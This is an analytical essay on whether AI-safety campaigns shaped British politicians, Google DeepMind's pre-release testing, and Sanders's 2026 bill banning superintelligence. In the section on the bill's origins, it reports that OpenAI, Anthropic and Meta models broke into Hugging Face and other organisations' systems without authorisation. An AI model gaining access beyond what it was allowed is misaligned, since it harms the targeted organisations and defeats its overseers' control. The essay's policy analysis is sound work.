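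ControlAI does well on the four questions if the outcome is the signatures, because it wrote the statement and asked lawmakers to sign it. It does less well if the outcome is a change in the law. Ministers rejected the British bill it drafted, and no confirmed report shows that Parliament adopted the earlier shutdown amendment. The Big Ask, Friends of the Earth's climate campaign, is a useful benchmark. A government climate bill appeared in the Queen's Speech 18 months after the campaign's launch and became law two years after that. But Friends of the Earth had far more staff than ControlAI, a coalition of over 100 organisations and about 200,000 people writing to their MPs.

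Signatories can also lose their seats before their support becomes useful. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI has recruited across the parties, which should protect it if any one of them is defeated, but it would still have to replace the signatories who lost their seats.

The assessment's figures on ministerial meetings may help explain why the many signatures have led to little legislation. It counted 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry. Of these, 314, or about five a week, were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI. ControlAI had none there. In the department's meetings on AI, industry representatives outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry combined.

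These figures show whom ministers hear from, but not that the companies talked them out of a ban. Ministers routinely meet companies, and one who had never done so might still worry that a ban would drive investment abroad. ControlAI also chose to concentrate on backbenchers. lgonza and the co-author acknowledge that its ministerial meetings are not directly comparable with the industry's.

### The letter to Google DeepMind

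PauseAI may have changed a company's conduct. In August 2025 it published an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that AI companies had made the year before. Sixty-three British politicians signed it. TIME's story about the letter established that Google had not given the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests new models, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. A few months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK calls this notable in its account of the year's work but does not claim that the letter caused it.

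The timing is consistent with the letter having influenced Google. The letter also made a specific complaint that Google could easily fix, and Google did what the complaint implied it should. The result matched the demand more closely than in most of these campaigns.

Neither Google, the institute nor any of the signatories is known to have said that the letter affected the decision. Other explanations are plausible. The institute may have pressed for access in private, or Google may have wanted help from the institute's testers with a more capable model. Google may also have regarded early access as its normal practice and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the exception.

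A simple formula shows why that last possibility matters. Suppose the letter could only have made sharing more likely. Then, given that Google did share the model, the chance that the letter made the difference is:

(p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

Here p₀ is the chance that Google would have shared Gemini 3 Pro without the letter, and p₁ is the chance with it. If p₁ was 80 per cent and p₀ was 60 per cent, there is a 25 per cent chance that the letter made the difference. If p₀ was only 20 per cent, that chance rises to 75 per cent. All these inputs are guesses. A record of which earlier Google models the institute had tested before release would narrow the range for p₀ considerably, but one model before the letter and one after it are not enough.

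The letter is easier to connect with events in Parliament. Several MPs who signed it spoke that December in the Westminster Hall debate that PauseAI UK had proposed. They may have been interested in AI anyway, but PauseAI UK had a part in both the letter and the debate.

If the letter did change Google's decision, the effect was useful but small. The institute could check the model for dangerous abilities before its public release, but Google remained free to develop and release it. PauseAI wants companies to stop building more powerful models, and early testing does little to bring that about. The case is more interesting as evidence about method, since campaigners may be able to hold a company to its own promise even when they cannot get it to make an expensive new one.

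### What the American ban would do

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and published the text on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, so the demand for a ban has support from senior figures on the American left.

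The bill counts a system as superintelligent if it matches people across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, a system also counts if it could plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", including by undermining the American government. A company that broke the ban would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. A person could go to prison for up to 20 years.

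Development of advanced AI would also pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Roll Call reports that companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, and work with the State Department towards international agreements.

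The bill's widest restriction covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the ability to automate AI research, to deceive people and to help design biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits. When the sponsors announced the text, they said that current models can already automate research and hack into computers, so by their own description the bill would outlaw systems that companies use now. Reason is a libertarian magazine and hostile to most regulation, but its reading of the text seems fair. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

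Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence (S. 5493) has not yet changed the law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted tighter oversight. There is no confirmed report of a committee vote on the bill. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reported that Sanders was still urging colleagues to pass a pause and a ban at the start of December. The bill will lapse if it is not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

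Casar has already suggested a narrower "skinny bill" for the next Congress against recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design better AI systems. He thinks some Republicans might support it. According to Reason, he posted "Ban RSI" online a day after METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. This suggests that technical evidence can influence at least one sponsor of the earlier bill very quickly.

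### Where Sanders got the idea

Sanders had been in contact with campaigners for months before he announced the bill. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April that Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research had appeared with him in a viral video about superhuman AI. On 29 April Sanders held a panel at the Capitol with American and Chinese researchers (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*, 2026). The speakers included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, according to *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), a podcast episode that mocks the event.

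An earlier bill is better evidence than these meetings. In March 2026 Sanders drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would halt data centre construction until Congress passed an AI safety law. Its findings open with warnings from experts and industry leaders and cite the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter and its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Sanders or his staff had therefore read both texts at least five months before he proposed a ban. Few of the campaigns' other claims are documented this clearly.

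ControlAI's part is harder to establish. The assessment by lgonza and the co-author does not name the 18 members of Congress that ControlAI had met, so it is unclear whether Sanders or Casar was among them. ControlAI's plan and the American bill share one term, as the plan refers to "precursor technologies" and the bill bans precursor characteristics. But "precursor" is an obvious word, and two groups of drafters could easily have chosen it independently.

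The ban also only partly matches the demands of the campaigners known to be linked to it. The Future of Life Institute asked for a conditional prohibition, while Sanders wants a permanent one. His temporary pause on other advanced AI resembles PauseAI's demand, but no record shows that he took it from PauseAI.

Sanders himself gave a different reason for acting in September, pointing to that summer's break-ins by AI models. MeriTalk reports that the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face also got into four other public services, that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, and that one of Meta's models hacked another company. On 10 August, Sanders (2026) cited these incidents in a letter asking the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development, and wrote that he and his Senate colleagues would act if they did not. He announced the bill less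 than four weeks later. His accompanying article, *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026), opens with messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another.

Other politicians responded to the same events. Common Dreams reports that on the day Sanders announced his bill, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would produce voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. Possible presidential candidates also hurried to publish plans that month. We would expect a burst of proposals from people with such different views if the incidents had prompted them.

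But Sanders was interested in AI risk before the July incidents. He had already warned in his Wall Street Journal article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, that AI might kill "maybe the human race". Earlier still, *‘Slow this thing down’* reported that he had called for a slowdown while at Stanford, after several meetings with technology executives. Those executives may have alarmed him as much as any campaigner did.

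The campaigns probably influenced Sanders's decision to propose a permanent ban on superintelligence in September 2026, but it is much less likely that they determined the timing. Given his long hostility to the AI companies and the news that summer, he would probably have proposed something severe without them. He might have extended his data-centre moratorium or demanded a new regulator. A permanent ban was a less obvious choice for a politician whose main concern had been workers and billionaires. The campaigns had spent two years making that demand familiar, and his own earlier bill cited one of their texts.

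Campaigners also disagree about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that his group preferred "a more measured approach". A bill this broad puts the most ambitious version of the demand before Congress, but it may also let opponents argue that a ban on superintelligence would forbid the AI people already use.

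### Why company leaders began to ask for a slowdown

By September the heads of several AI companies also wanted more government oversight. Cappelletti writes that Amodei, Altman and Musk disagreed with Trump about it. On the day the text of Sanders's bill came out, Barrett reported that company heads were urging the United Nations to act. Some companies paused part of their own work that autumn.

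These changes came after three years of campaigning, but the campaigns had been just as active in 2024 and 2025, when the companies showed little interest in slowing down. The break-ins were new, and they embarrassed the companies and exposed them to legal trouble, since Sanders called the attack on Hugging Face a clear violation of federal law. In an interview quoted by Common Dreams, Altman said OpenAI had "needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security". He was describing a problem inside the company, and no known statement by him or any other company head credits a march, a briefing or a hunger strike.

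Companies can also gain from calling for rules. If all of them have to slow down, none falls behind its competitors, and a company that helps write the rules may avoid a harsher law. Sanders had already threatened such a law. If campaigners influenced Sanders, and his threat influenced the companies, the campaigns had an indirect effect. But both steps are uncertain, so an indirect effect of this kind is less likely than either step alone.

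Campaigns may also influence companies through their employees. Several current staff of AI companies endorsed the Sanders bill, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". His statement resembles MIRI's own publications, but people who work on AI had been reading and arguing about extinction for many years before the public campaigns began. Shepard and Birnbaum (2026), in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*, traced the anxiety in Washington that September to warnings from Silicon Valley researchers, so alarm seems to have spread from the industry to politicians at least as much as the other way.

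Sanders's letter quotes the companies' promises to pause or halt development, made by Anthropic in 2023 and by OpenAI and Meta in 2025. He treated Anthropic's promise as still binding, although the company had dropped it that February. That reversal supports ControlAI's early complaint that such promises were only voluntary, but the promises also let Sanders demand a pause in the companies' own words.
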